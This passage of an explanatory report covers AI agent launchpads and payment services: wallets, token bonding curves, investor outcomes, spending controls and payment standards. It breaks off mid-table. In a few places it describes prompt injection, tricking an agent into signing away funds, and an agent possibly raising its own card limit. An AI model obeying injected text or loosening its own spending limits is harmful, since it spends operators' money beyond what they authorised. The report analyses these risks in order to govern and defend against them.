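# Governing platforms that let non-experts launch AI agents with wallets and social media accounts

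## What agent launchpads are and which companies stand behind them

An agent launchpad is a service that lets people with little or no programming skill launch an AI agent. Depending on the service, the agent may hold money, buy things, trade crypto, send email or post on a social network under its own name. The best-known early example appeared in crypto in 2024. By the end of 2026, products from companies as large as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had extended a similar ability to ordinary bank cards. Each agent depends on several companies for its model, its money and its audience, and how those companies divide the work shapes most disputes about who is responsible when an agent does harm.

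### Models, agents and tools

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, having learned from a vast body of human writing. By itself it can explain how to pay a bill but cannot pay one. It becomes part of an AI agent when other software gives it tools, which are functions it can call by name to do things like search the web, send an email or transfer funds. The model writes the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The surrounding software performs the action and returns the result as text, and the model then picks its next step. This loop can run for a long time without anyone approving the steps. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes much the same division of labour, in which a person states a goal in ordinary language and the model plans and calls tools to reach it. The person or firm that sets the goal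 is the agent's operator.

The software around the model, not the model itself, moves money, and it can do this because it holds credentials. A common credential is an API key, a secret string of characters that a program sends to an online service in place of a password. The service will do whatever the key permits for anyone who presents it.

Relying on text also creates a weakness, because an operator's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, an agent obeys an instruction contained in text it was only meant to read as content. Base (the crypto exchange Coinbase's blockchain network) warns in *Virtuals Plugin*, its technical guide to one launchpad, that everything in an agent's inbox is untrusted. It advises showing links to the user instead of letting the agent follow them.

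### Wallets, keys and custody

A wallet is software or an account that holds the credentials needed to authorise payments. For a bank card, these are the card number, expiry date and security code. Crypto wallets hold a private key, which is a long secret number used to sign each transfer. Anyone who copies the key can spend the money.

Crypto exists as entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger copied in full on many computers. Once enough of them accept an entry, nobody can erase it. The ledger lists addresses instead of names. People can also publish programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, which hold funds and pay them out by fixed rules. In most cases, even their creators cannot alter them afterwards. Anyone can use a smart contract to create a token, a tradable unit that may stand for a currency, a stake in a project or a joke. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to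 keep its value equal to that of a currency, usually the dollar.

Custody is the power to move someone else's assets or block their movement. Governments have long made use of banks' custody of deposits. Know-your-customer (KYC) laws require financial firms to identify customers and assess the risk they pose, so that a bank can stop a dangerous customer's transfers. Marino and Juels argue that blockchains remove this control by design, since generally nobody can freeze an account or reverse a payment. They note that exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money and companies that keep users' private keys can still refuse customers, and that some stablecoin issuers have written freezing powers into their contracts.

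Those exceptions cover much of what launchpads use. Virtuals, the launchpad in Base's guide, lets agents sell services to one another, and the seller receives payment in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, according to Privy's *Virtuals EconomyOS*. The payment goes to an embedded wallet, which one service creates inside its own product while a specialist provider manages the keys. Privy is the default provider for Virtuals. Marino and Juels are right about the ledger, but whether they are right about a particular agent depends on how much of its money passes through firms that can refuse to handle it.

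### The chain behind one agent

An operator might create an agent on Virtuals and connect it to an account on the social network X. Virtuals provides the agent's email address, and Privy provides its wallet. To get the agent a virtual Visa card, the operator signs up with a separate firm, agentcard.ai, and attaches a source of funds through the payment company Stripe, as Base explains. A language model from another company may choose the agent's actions.

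| Party | What it supplies | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The goal and the money | The results, plus whatever record of activity the launchpad displays |
| Launchpad (Virtuals) | One place to create the agent and connect its tools | The operator's account, and the email and card requests that pass through its servers |
| Model developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | The language model that picks each action | The text that reaches a model on its own servers, often without the operator's name |
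| Software framework (ElizaOS, OpenClaw) | The code that joins the model to its tools | Usually nothing, because the code runs on other people's machines |
| Wallet provider (Privy) | The keys, and the signatures they produce | Each transaction, without the conversation that led to it |
| Payment network or blockchain (Visa, Base) | The movement of the money | On a card network, the card, merchant and amount; on a blockchain, amounts and addresses that anyone can read |
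| Social platform (X) | The account and the audience | The posts and how the account behaves, without the instructions behind them |

Every company in the table, from the launchpad down, is an intermediary between the operator and the agent's effects. An intermediary that can detect, prevent or reverse harm is a control point. The right-hand column helps show why choosing one is hard. A wallet provider may see an agent empty its account but be unable to tell whether the operator asked for that. The model developer may see the request without ever learning where the money went.

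Some of this blindness is deliberate and useful. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when a user approves a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. A leak from the merchant's database therefore exposes less. OpenAI calls the substitute a payment token, which is unrelated to crypto tokens.

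Other products combine these parts. In August 2026 the crypto payments company MoonPay put its wallet tool, PayBox, inside X's chatbot, Grok, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *X’s AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto*. This brought a payment tool, a model and a social network into one chat window. OpenAI supplies both the model and the wallet in ChatGPT. Firms that combine parts in this way are likely to see more of what an agent does than Privy or Visa can, and they have fewer other companies to blame when something goes wrong.

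### Four kinds of service

The services differ mainly in who runs the software and whose account holds the money.

Virtuals is a managed launchpad that can also issue a tradable token for an agent. Its agent system, EconomyOS, combines a wallet, payment cards, an inbox, computing power and a market where agents hire one another, according to Virtuals' *EconomyOS integration guide*. The token raises money by letting strangers fund an agent or bet on it, so people who never gave the agent an instruction may lose money. Virtuals no longer requires a token. As of October 2026, an agent could do paid work there without one, according to Coin Bureau, a crypto trade site.

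An open-source framework is free code that anyone can download and run. The makers of ElizaOS, one such framework, offer a "Token Launcher" agent that creates joke tokens, manages the pool of funds that lets people trade them, and promotes them online. OpenClaw, another framework, runs on the user's own device and connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). Frameworks tend to require more skill than launchpads, and they fit the definition of a launchpad only loosely, since no company has to run the agent. This makes them harder to govern, because a framework's developers cannot shut down a copy on someone's laptop the way Virtuals can close an account.

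Bankr is a chat service that makes trades when users type what to buy or sell. In November 2026 it added a link to Coinbase accounts that lets eligible users view their holdings and trade crypto, stocks and futures, according to EconoTimes' *Bankr Brings Coinbase Portfolio Access and Trading Into Chat* (2026). Where the user decides on each trade, a service like this is a borderline case between an agent and a convenient way to place orders.

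The remaining kind uses an account that the customer already has. With Coinbase for Agents, which launched in June 2026, a user links an existing Coinbase account to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The agent can work from the main balance or from a separate portfolio where it cannot see the user's other holdings. According to Riley (2026), in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*, users can ask the agent for a single recommendation, have it make one trade a day for a week, or let it pursue an investment thesis by itself. Coinbase applies the same transaction monitoring to these payments as to the rest of its business, whereas monitoring for a framework on a laptop depends on which wallet the operator connects.

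ChatGPT Wallet belongs here too, though perhaps not yet as a full agent, because the user must approve every purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, calls an agent with that restriction "a faster checkout button" (Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). Constantin reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. If so, ChatGPT Wallet could become a full agent through a change of settings, without the release of a new product that a regulator might notice.

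The borders between the four are porous in any case. Bankr now reaches into Coinbase accounts, and Virtuals agents carry Visa cards.

### From Truth Terminal to ChatGPT Wallet

Truth Terminal was the most famous of the early crypto agents. In 2024 it received a crypto wallet containing $GOAT, a "meme token", whose appeal rests on a joke and the attention the joke attracts. Marino and Juels recount that the agent promoted the token and its value rose above $1 million. No business backed that value, but for a token of this type it was enough that the agent had an audience to sell it to.

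In the same year, Coinbase released AgentKit, a set of tools that let developers give agents wallets. In May 2025 it released x402, a standard that lets a website charge an agent in stablecoins, for example for a single paywalled report, without a login or subscription. According to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026), the name comes from a payments feature in the original design of the web that had gone unused.

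AgentKit was for people who write code, while chat products reached everyone else. OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025). A month later, PayPal agreed to embed its digital wallet there, according to Bloomberg's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI shelved this first attempt at in-chat checkout in 2026, as Wagman notes.

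OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that grew out of it, drew the most attention in early 2026. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February, and Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook. Sobhan reported that critics had meanwhile noticed that people seemed to have written many of Moltbook's posts. Even on a site for agents, then, outsiders could not be sure which accounts were agents.

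Several payment products followed within months. In May Coinbase opened wallets on its Base network to AI assistants, and in June it launched Coinbase for Agents. In July MoonPay announced PayBox, a shopping wallet for "non-technical" users of Claude and ChatGPT, according to Roberts (2026), in *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*. ChatGPT Wallet launched on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. So far only US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan can use it, but 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*.

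No one knows how fast the rest will follow. Coinbase, which sells accounts for agents, cites projections that agents could handle about 20% of e-commerce by 2030. But some large merchants are resisting agents. Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in the week ChatGPT Wallet launched that it would block them from booking tickets.

### Who answers for the agent

At each step in this history, operators have needed to know less. Truth Terminal was a curiosity of the crypto world, and AgentKit was designed for developers. A Virtuals operator can create an agent by supplying a name and a description, and a PayBox customer only has to connect a wallet to a chatbot. This ease of use makes the services appealing but also awkward to govern, because we usually hold people accountable for a tool they set running on the grounds that they had some idea of what it would do.

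Virtuals describes an agent's wallet as one that the agent's creator "fully owns and controls". The creator may own the wallet, but it is harder to believe that they control it if they have never heard of prompt injection and their agent signs transactions without human approval for each one, as in the arrangement Privy documents. Other parties could also deny responsibility. Wagman considers a purchase that the user authorised and the merchant delivered, but that was not what the user wanted. The loss could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, the merchant whose own agent bargained hard, the platform that ranked the options or the firm that processed the payment. In Wagman's view, no current rule settles which of them should bear it. Marino and Juels add a harder case, in which the agent acts under a pseudonym and victims cannot find an operator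 to pursue.

Who, then, should answer for an agent whose operator may not understand what it can do?

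## How an agent is launched and what it then does

Suppose Dana, who does not write code, wants an agent that sells logo designs and advertises them on X. Dana can set one up on Virtuals' website or ask an AI assistant to do it. Base gives "Create a Virtuals agent with email and a payment card" as a sample request for assistants that can call outside services. Dana would approve a sign-in and open a few links, but would probably not notice how many decisions Virtuals had already made through its default settings.

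### The wallet and its signer

Creating the agent is free, according to Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026*. Virtuals creates a wallet at the same time. The wallet's blockchain address serves as the agent's identity, and the agent's email, card and token all attach to it. An operator can also choose to list the agent in a public registry.

At first the agent can receive money but not send it. To send money it needs a signer, an extra key that Dana's computer generates and keeps in the protected store it uses for passwords. Dana approves the signer once, in a browser. Virtuals explains that the agent can then pay without asking. Dana can cancel the signer without replacing the wallet.

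Virtuals also limits whom a new agent can pay. According to Virtuals Protocol's *acp-cli*, the manual for its command-line program, a new wallet starts in "Restricted" mode and can send transactions only to Virtuals' smart contracts. Dana can lift the restriction or use a newer setting that allows payments only to listed addresses. Tiger Research's *Virtuals Protocol* also describes a stricter option, in which the owner approves payments by hand. It compares the whole scheme to raising a child's allowance as the child grows up.

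This is a cautious default, and it also suits Virtuals, since the wallet's money can go only into Virtuals' own market. An operator who wants the agent to trade anywhere else has to loosen the setting. When the restriction blocks a payment, the user sees only a generic "Bad Request" error, so some people will probably switch the restriction off, thinking they are fixing a fault.

The restriction covers transactions that the agent sends to the blockchain, but not messages that it only signs. Some tokens, including USDC, let whoever holds a suitably signed message move the funds. Unless another check catches such messages, someone could trick the agent into signing away its balance even with the default restriction in place.

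### An inbox, a card and an X account

The agent needs an email address mostly to receive codes from other websites. When it signs up for an outside service, it checks its inbox every few seconds for up to two minutes, copies the one-time code and enters it. This shows that the user controls the inbox, but not whether the user is a person.

The payment card takes more steps. Besides signing up with agentcard.ai and attaching a source of funds, Dana gives a name and phone number and sets a total spending limit of at least $1. The agent can then issue itself single-use cards for whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $75. Dana doesn't choose the $75 ceiling either, and it does little to cap losses because the agent can ask for another card. Losses therefore depend on the total limit, but the command that sets it is in the same toolkit as the command that issues cards. An agent with access to both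 might be able to raise its own limit, which Dana may not expect. The toolkit also lets the agent read the codes that card issuers send to check that the real cardholder is making a purchase.

Virtuals Protocol's *openclaw-acp* lists a feature for connecting an X account, which lets the agent act on X under its own name. Dana's agent can now advertise, answer customers and take payment. It can also issue a token if Dana wants to raise money from strangers.

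### Issuing a token on a bonding curve

An agent can issue a token only once. On the standard route, this costs 100 VIRTUAL, the Virtuals platform's own token, plus a small network fee. Buyers of Dana's token must pay in VIRTUAL, so every launch on this route creates some demand for VIRTUAL.

A bonding curve sets the token's price. It is a formula that raises the price as people buy and lowers it as they sell, so trading can start before anyone has offered to take the other side. A common version keeps this product constant:

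VIRTUAL in the pool × agent tokens left in the pool = *k*

In this example, Dana's pool starts with 1,000 million tokens, the formula treats it as already holding 6,000 VIRTUAL, and there are no fees. Counting tokens in millions, *k* is 6,000 × 1,000 = 6,000,000. Dana adds 2,000 VIRTUAL, which raises the VIRTUAL counted by the formula to 8,000, so the tokens left must fall to 6,000,000 ÷ 8,000 = 750 million. Dana receives the other 250 million. Two strangers, Ben and Chloe, then spend 2,000 VIRTUAL each, and Dana sells.

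| Trade | VIRTUAL in the pool | Tokens left (millions) | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6,000 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| Dana pays 2,000 for 250 million | 8,000 | 750 | 10.7 |
| Ben pays 2,000 for 150 million | 10,000 | 600 | 16.7 |
| Chloe pays 2,000 for 100 million | 12,000 | 500 | 24.0 |
| Dana sells 250 million for 4,000 | 8,000 | 750 | 10.7 |

Dana's money has doubled. If Ben and then Chloe also sell, Ben gets back 1,333 VIRTUAL and Chloe gets back 667. Their combined loss of 2,000 equals Dana's gain. The agent has not designed any logos, and the formula does not depend on whether it ever does.

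The example also shows why a token's "market value" can mislead. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. After Chloe's purchase it was 24,000 VIRTUAL, although the three buyers had together put in only 6,000 and could never have taken out more than that.

These assumptions are close to a curve that Virtuals has used. *Virtuals*, an older guide to the platform, reports that 2,000 VIRTUAL bought 24.8% of a new token and gave it a market value of about 10,600 VIRTUAL. The assumptions reproduce these figures when a 1% fee on purchases is included.

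Once a pool has collected 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token "graduates" to Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. In the example, the price would by then be 64 times its starting level. Virtuals locks the claims on the new pool for ten years, which normally stops a creator from emptying the pool and disappearing. Creators can still sell their own tokens, as Dana did.

Creators can add options to the launch. One taxes the earliest purchases at up to 99%, to discourage "snipers", who use software to buy in the first seconds and resell to slower buyers. Another sets aside a quarter of all tokens for the team and a quarter for later fundraising. A third gives the founder 60 days to decide whether to commit to the project, with conditional refunds if the founder backs out.

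### Who earns the fees

On the standard route, Virtuals takes 1% of every trade in an agent's token, gives 70% of that to the creator and keeps 30%. If everyone in the example sells, the trades total about 12,000 VIRTUAL, and Dana would earn roughly 84 VIRTUAL in fees and Virtuals 36. Both earn the same from a sale as from a purchase of equal size, so a token that many people buy and then abandon can still pay its creator well.

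Coin Bureau, which checked the fee rules in October 2026, found no general right for token holders to share in an agent's earnings. Holders receive a share only if the particular project has built one in, and trading fees can go to the agent's wallet or to a chosen developer, with none reaching ordinary holders. Tiger Research, by contrast, describes a hypothetical investor who automatically receives earnings in proportion to the tokens held.

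Agents also earn fees by working for one another. According to Blockworks, a crypto data and news company, 60% of job fees go to the agent's team and 30% go to buying back the agent's token. The remaining 10% presumably goes to Virtuals.

### How the agent picks its next action

Virtuals has its own planning software, GAME, which divides decisions between two levels. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes a high-level planner that chooses among specialised "workers", each of which runs a series of functions. Dana's agent might have one worker for marketing and another for design. Given the goal of selling logos, the planner picks the marketing worker, which picks the function that posts to X. The result goes back to the planner for the next round.

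According to Virtuals Protocol's *game-node*, the developer writes a short description of each worker and each function, and the model reads these descriptions to decide what to call at both levels. A function can be any program. If a developer describes a function that sells tokens as one that "rebalances the account", the model has only that description to judge it by.

Operators can use another model or framework instead of GAME. The agent can then work from the *acp-cli* manual, which Virtuals wrote for models to read and which contains perhaps the least visible default. For any task that another agent might do better, Virtuals instructs the model to "prefer hiring a specialist agent" on its own marketplace, and to do the work itself only if two searches there find nobody. Hiring a specialist may often be sensible, but it spends Dana's money in a market where Virtuals earns fees, and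 Dana has little reason to read the instruction.

On this marketplace, a smart contract holds the payment for a job in escrow until the work is done. In an example from Privy, a buyer's agent deposits $5 in USDC for a logo due within an hour, and the seller's agent submits the logo. The contract pays the seller if the buyer's agent approves the logo and refunds the buyer if the agent rejects it. Escrow protects sellers from buyers who have no money, but not from dishonest ones, because the buyer's agent sees the finished logo before deciding whether to accept it. Some jobs use a separate evaluator, which should reduce this risk.

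### The same agent on ElizaOS

On ElizaOS, Dana would have to do much more. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes how the operator chooses a model and writes a "character file" that sets out the agent's background, knowledge and posting style. When a message arrives, the software gives the model facts such as the wallet balance and recent prices, the model picks an action, and a further step updates the agent's memory.

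ElizaOS agents trade through optional plugins rather than the core program. The registry held more than 90 plugins when Yu and colleagues examined it. Without a suitable plugin, an agent can discuss markets but cannot buy anything. Virtuals also leaves trading to plugins, but unlike ElizaOS, it gives every agent a preconfigured wallet.

| Decision | On Virtuals | On ElizaOS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the software runs | Virtuals' hosted service or the operator's own machine | Any machine the operator chooses |
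| Whether the agent has a wallet | Always | Only if the operator connects one |
| Whom the wallet can pay | By default, only Virtuals' contracts | Anyone the plugin's code allows |
| When the agent hires others | By default, whenever a specialist might do better | Only if the operator arranges it |
| Who takes a cut of token trades | The creator and Virtuals | Depends on where the operator issues the token |

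ElizaOS operators still depend on whoever wrote the trading plugin, because that person decided what it checks before it sends money. Gao and colleagues call careful checks essential wherever an action has financial consequences, but they leave these to developers. One of their design principles is "Roughness is better", meaning that a simple and slightly incomplete program is better than a thorough one that is hard to maintain. That is a reasonable way to build free software quickly, but it is less reassuring when the software holds other people's savings.

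### What a sample of ten agents did

Yu and colleagues also investigated what agents like these do with money. They started with about 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI and kept the 1,035 that worked on open blockchain markets, existed mainly for investment and advertised their use of AI. They then picked ten, favouring the largest of each type, and do not claim that the ten represent the rest. All three authors have ties to crypto organisations, so any bias they have is probably not against the industry.

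Only three of the ten in the sample, Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena, traded with pooled funds. Two put users' money into passive arrangements that earn a return, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Even for the three traders, the study could not confirm that an AI was making the decisions. A blockchain records that a wallet's key signed a transaction, but not whether a language model, a simple script or a person used the key.

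Interviews with the teams behind the two frameworks support this. The Eliza team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team described most agents on its platform as basic connections to other services, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level". These are only two teams, but both had a commercial reason to make their agents sound more capable. The interviews come from a study covering October 2024 to November 2025, and models have improved since then, so autonomous trading may now be more common.

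Many of the agents also had little to trade with. Axelrod's token reached a market value of $22.7 million, but the treasury the agent managed never held more than $2,244, a ratio of about 10,000 to one. For established blockchain lending and trading services, the comparable ratio is below one. People who bought the token at its peak may have been betting on what the agent would become, or on finding a later buyer, but they were not paying for a share of its portfolio.

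### How their investors fared

The data on investors' results cover eleven projects on Solana, another blockchain, and the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens. The Virtuals agents were excluded because buyers there must first acquire VIRTUAL, which makes it hard to tell which agent the money was meant for. Each wallet's gain or loss was calculated from its balance at the end of each day. Any increase was counted as a purchase at that day's median price and any decrease as a sale, and the paper gain or loss on whatever the wallet still held was then added.

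By the end of February 2026, the wallets were down a combined $191.7 million, and 62% had lost money. The tokens had fallen an average of 93% from their peaks. SOL, Solana's own currency, fell 54% from peak to trough during the study period, so a general slump in crypto explains only part of this.

About $166 million of the $191.7 million net loss came from one project, Aiccelerate DAO, which had only about 1% of the wallets. Most people lost very little. The median holder of Eliza's token was down $3.93, and even at Aiccelerate the median loss was $29.69. The total amount that changed hands was much larger than the net loss. The 2,590 most successful wallets, 1% of the winners, took $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of the gains. This implies that all the winners together gained about $2.2 billion and the losers lost about $2.4 billion.

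Some of the extreme results may be errors, because the method does not distinguish gifts or transfers from purchases. A founder who received free tokens would appear to have bought them at the market price, and to have lost money if the price then fell. One wallet shows a loss of $96.8 million on Truth Terminal's token, but it seems more likely to belong to an exchange or an insider than to a fan. Such errors would make insiders look less successful than they were.

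The projects' own treasuries, meanwhile, were up $34.3 million on paper. Buying a project's token was largely a separate bet from investing alongside its agent. Treasury gains did not reliably reach token holders, and Truth Terminal's holders were ahead in total while its treasury was down. Yu and colleagues compare the pattern of gains to that of a Ponzi scheme, in which early entrants profit at the expense of later ones, though they do not accuse the platforms of designing it that way. The example of Dana, Ben and Chloe shows how an ordinary bonding curve can produce the same pattern without anyone lying.

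### How many agents there are, and who holds the value

Yu and colleagues report that more than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025, less than a year after the platform's token launches began. Virtuals put the total above 18,000 in February 2026. Taken at face value, these rounded figures imply that launches slowed from roughly 1,500 a month to about 200.

Launches probably began to slow in early 2025, when the market fell. The combined value of agent tokens peaked that January and had fallen 88% to 99% by mid-year. Platform fees fell more slowly, from $20.6 million in the last quarter of 2024 to $19.5 million, $10.8 million and $7.0 million in the next three quarters, according to DefiLlama's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)*. Fees depend on trading as well as new launches, so they are only a rough guide to when launches slowed.

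The latest count, from LeoDex's *Virtuals Protocol launches four modular token options for founders* in June 2026, is much higher, at more than 44,000 projects. If that is comparable with the February figure, about 26,000 projects appeared in about four months, after about 1,000 in the previous five. Cheap agents without tokens could have caused a surge, but the two totals may count different things. Virtuals reports that a little over 2,000 agents have joined its job market, which is probably closer to the number that have tried to do paid work.

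Estimates of Virtuals' market share need similar care. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Virtuals accounted for about 90% ($409 million) of the market value of the 13 projects in their sample with listed tokens. They chose the projects as representative examples, not as a complete list. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) covers 979 tokens, 25 of them worth more than $100 million each, so Virtuals must hold far less than 90% of that wider market.

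Value is also concentrated in the wider market, though not in one company. The top ten of the 979 tokens account for 57.8% of total value, and the typical token is dormant. The number of agents launched on a launchpad is therefore a poor guide to how many are still active.

### How much is autonomous and how much is speculation

By October 2026, agents on Virtuals had completed about 2.28 million paid jobs and earned $4.08 million, or about $1.79 a job, according to unaudited platform figures reported by Coin Bureau. Nearly half the jobs went to one agent, Ethy AI, which carries out blockchain transactions for users at an average of 52 cents each. Hardly anyone would approve a million jobs at that price one by one, so much of the activity must be automated.

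Automated activity is not necessarily autonomous, though. For example, a standing order to buy $10 of a token every Monday runs without supervision but involves no judgement by a model. Job counts and blockchain data cannot be used to distinguish the two. The evidence is enough to guess that agents making their own financial decisions were a small minority in 2025, but not to estimate a percentage.

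The evidence that speculation dominates is stronger, because payments are easier to trace. In the 30 days to early October 2026, Virtuals' products generated $529,198 in fees. Virtuals kept 30% of this, the same share it keeps of token-trading fees, so most of the fees probably came from trading. At 1% a trade, they would imply around $50 million in token trades. Virtuals has run its job market for more than 18 months, so agents have earned on average less than $230,000 a month from work. People seem to be paying more than twice as much in token-trading fees as they pay agents for work.

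Even that income may overstate the demand for agents' work. In February 2026 Virtuals announced rewards of up to $1 million a month for agents that qualify. That is several times what agents earn from jobs in an average month, so some jobs may exist mainly to collect the rewards. The platform's favourite measure, "agentic GDP", is even less informative. It can include the value of trades, so moving the same money back and forth would raise it, although Tiger Research presents it as the output of agents' work.

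Yu and colleagues suggest that agents could publish signed records linking each decision to the trade that followed, so outsiders could check how autonomous the agents are. For now, the best evidence of autonomy is in the logs of whoever runs the agent.

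## What limits an agent's spending

Dana's agent can pay without asking, so the most it can lose depends on limits that somebody set beforehand. Coinbase's guide for users of Coinbase for Agents includes a sample market research request with a budget, "Spend no more than 1 USDC total". In the same guide, Coinbase warns that its servers do not enforce instructions to the agent. They do cap each payment for data at 5 USDC, so an agent that misread the request could exceed the budget with its first purchase and then make another.

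A spending limit is reliable only if someone other than the agent enforces it, because the agent can make mistakes. Fireblocks, which manages crypto keys for companies, takes this approach. According to its *x402 agent spending controls*, the agent never holds a key and must ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. A company can therefore cap each purchase, set a budget, restrict payments to approved sellers and require approval for large sums, regardless of what the agent believes.

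### Six controls and who enforces them

| Control | Who sets it | Who enforces it | What a deceived or mistaken agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each purchase | The service, or an operator who asks for it | Whoever releases the payment | Put a bad purchase in front of a user who approves it |
| Spending cap | Usually the operator | A wallet provider, card issuer or smart contract | Waste everything up to the cap |
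| List of permitted recipients | The operator or the launchpad | A wallet provider or smart contract | Buy the wrong thing from a permitted seller |
| Expiry date | The operator | A card issuer or smart contract | Spend badly before the date |
| Separate low-balance wallet | The operator | The exchange or blockchain, which rejects payments above the balance | Lose everything in that wallet |
| Signatures by more than one party | The operator or wallet provider | The other signers | Anything the other signers approve without checking |

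Approval works only if the screen shows the purchase correctly and the user reads it. It offers little protection if the agent can reach the channel the user approves through. Settings such as spending limits also offer little protection if the agent can change them. Coinbase makes a wallet for agents, separate from Coinbase for Agents, in which only the user can change the spending limits, through an interface the agent cannot open. On Virtuals, the command that sets the card limit is in the agent's own toolkit.

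Spending caps are easy to understand, but users can easily misjudge how much they allow in total. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes a smart contract that lets an agent spend up to a set amount of a particular token in each period. The cap renews every period, so a user who sets it at $50 a day allows up to $350 a week.

A list of permitted recipients usually protects more against theft, because a stranger who deceives an agent generally wants the money sent somewhere new. It doesn't stop the agent from overpaying a permitted shop. Expiry dates mostly end permissions that the user has forgotten. They offer little protection before then, because an agent can make hundreds of payments in a day before anyone looks.

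A separate wallet is the crudest of these controls and perhaps the most dependable, because even an agent that has been persuaded to overspend cannot spend money the wallet doesn't hold. Coinbase advises users to create a separate portfolio for the agent and fund it "with only what you're willing to risk". However, these portfolios handle only ordinary crypto trades, so a user who wants an agent to trade US futures must give it access to the default portfolio. Payments for data also come out of the user's main USDC balance. Spending limits do not cover transfers between a user's own portfolios, so the separation depends on which portfolios the user lets the agent access.

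Requiring several signatures protects against key theft. In Circle's *Agent Wallets*, a guide from the company that issues USDC, two parties hold shares of the signing key and the agent sees neither share. Neither Circle nor a thief who stole one share could move the money alone. But a deceived agent can still request a payment in the usual way, so preventing a bad payment depends on whether anyone checks the request before signing. Circle lets users set transfer limits, lists of permitted recipients and lists of blocked contracts. It also screens transfers against sanctions lists, which would stop a payment to a sanctioned address but not a $400 payment for a logo.

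### How AP2 records a mandate

Suppose a user tells an agent to spend up to $50 at one shop by Friday. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns this instruction into a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy, on what terms and until when. Anyone who checks the signature can detect later changes to the record.

AP2 uses a checkout mandate for the purchase and a payment mandate for the money. Each has an "open" version, which states the user's conditions, and a "closed" version, which authorises one specific purchase. UCP, a shopping standard that can carry AP2 mandates, requires both kinds. It describes the checkout mandate as protection for the business and the payment mandate as protection for the funds.

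A user who is present sees the finished checkout and approves it directly. When the user is away, the $50 instruction goes through these steps:

1. The user approves open mandates that name the shop, the $50 limit and the Friday deadline.
2. The agent fills a basket, which comes to $42, and the shop signs the checkout.
3. The agent picks the open mandates that fit and creates closed ones for this $42 purchase.
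4. The shop's payment processor accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt.

The third step may be unreliable because the AP2 specification doesn't cover how the agent picks a mandate, and it makes the agent responsible for not spending the same permission twice. An honest agent that keeps track of its spending will comply. If the agent is deceived or confused, someone later in the payment process has to notice that the $50 has already been spent.

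AP2 therefore produces good evidence of what the user approved, but it relies on the system that moves the money to stop a payment. On a card network, the company that issued a restricted card credential can check the merchant, amount and expiry date before paying. On a blockchain, the only check at that point is the token's smart contract, which never receives the mandate and enforces only the contents of a message signed by the wallet.

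### How x402 pays a website

Under the x402 standard, when an agent asks for a paid page, the website replies with the status code 402 and a list of requirements, including the amount, the token, the blockchain, the recipient's address and a time limit. The agent's wallet signs a payment message and sends it back. A "facilitator", a service that handles settlement for the website, checks the message and submits it to the blockchain.

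In the usual version, the signed message specifies the payer, the recipient and the exact amount. It also gives the earliest and latest times the payment can go through, and a number that works only once. The USDC contract checks all of these. For the $42 purchase, the contract would reject a payment to a different address, a payment of $43, or a payment after Friday if the wallet had set Friday as the deadline.

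The message doesn't include the $50 limit, so if the agent asks for a second payment of $42, the wallet will produce another valid signature unless something is tracking how much the agent has spent. The message also doesn't give the shop's name, so somebody has to work out which blockchain address belongs to the shop. Under x402, that address comes from the seller's own list of requirements.

Some wallet permissions enforce fewer limits than they appear to. An allowance authorises a named party to withdraw up to a certain sum, and that party chooses where the money goes. One common type of signed allowance has a deadline, but only for registering it on the blockchain. Once registered, the allowance stays open until the spender uses it or the user cancels it. A user who saw "$50", a shop's address and "Friday" on the screen could reasonably think all three were limits, when only the $50 was.

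### What the Notre Dame studies measured

Shengwei You and three co-authors at the University of Notre Dame published two papers on this problem in November 2026. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines the "authority gap" as the difference between what a mandate permits and what the signature permits. It compares 12 ways of authorising a crypto payment, including MandateLock, a repair it proposes. Four of the 12 show how much the choice of method matters for the $50 instruction.

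| What the wallet signs | Amount | Recipient | Friday deadline | Which order the payment is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual x402 payment in USDC | Enforced for this payment | Enforced | Enforced | Depends on the shop's records |
| Signed allowance for the shop | Enforced | Depends on the shop | Depends on the shop | Depends on the shop's records |
| Unlimited allowance for the shop | Depends on the shop | Depends on the shop | Depends on the shop | Depends on the shop's records |
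| Payment through MandateLock | Enforced for this payment | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced |

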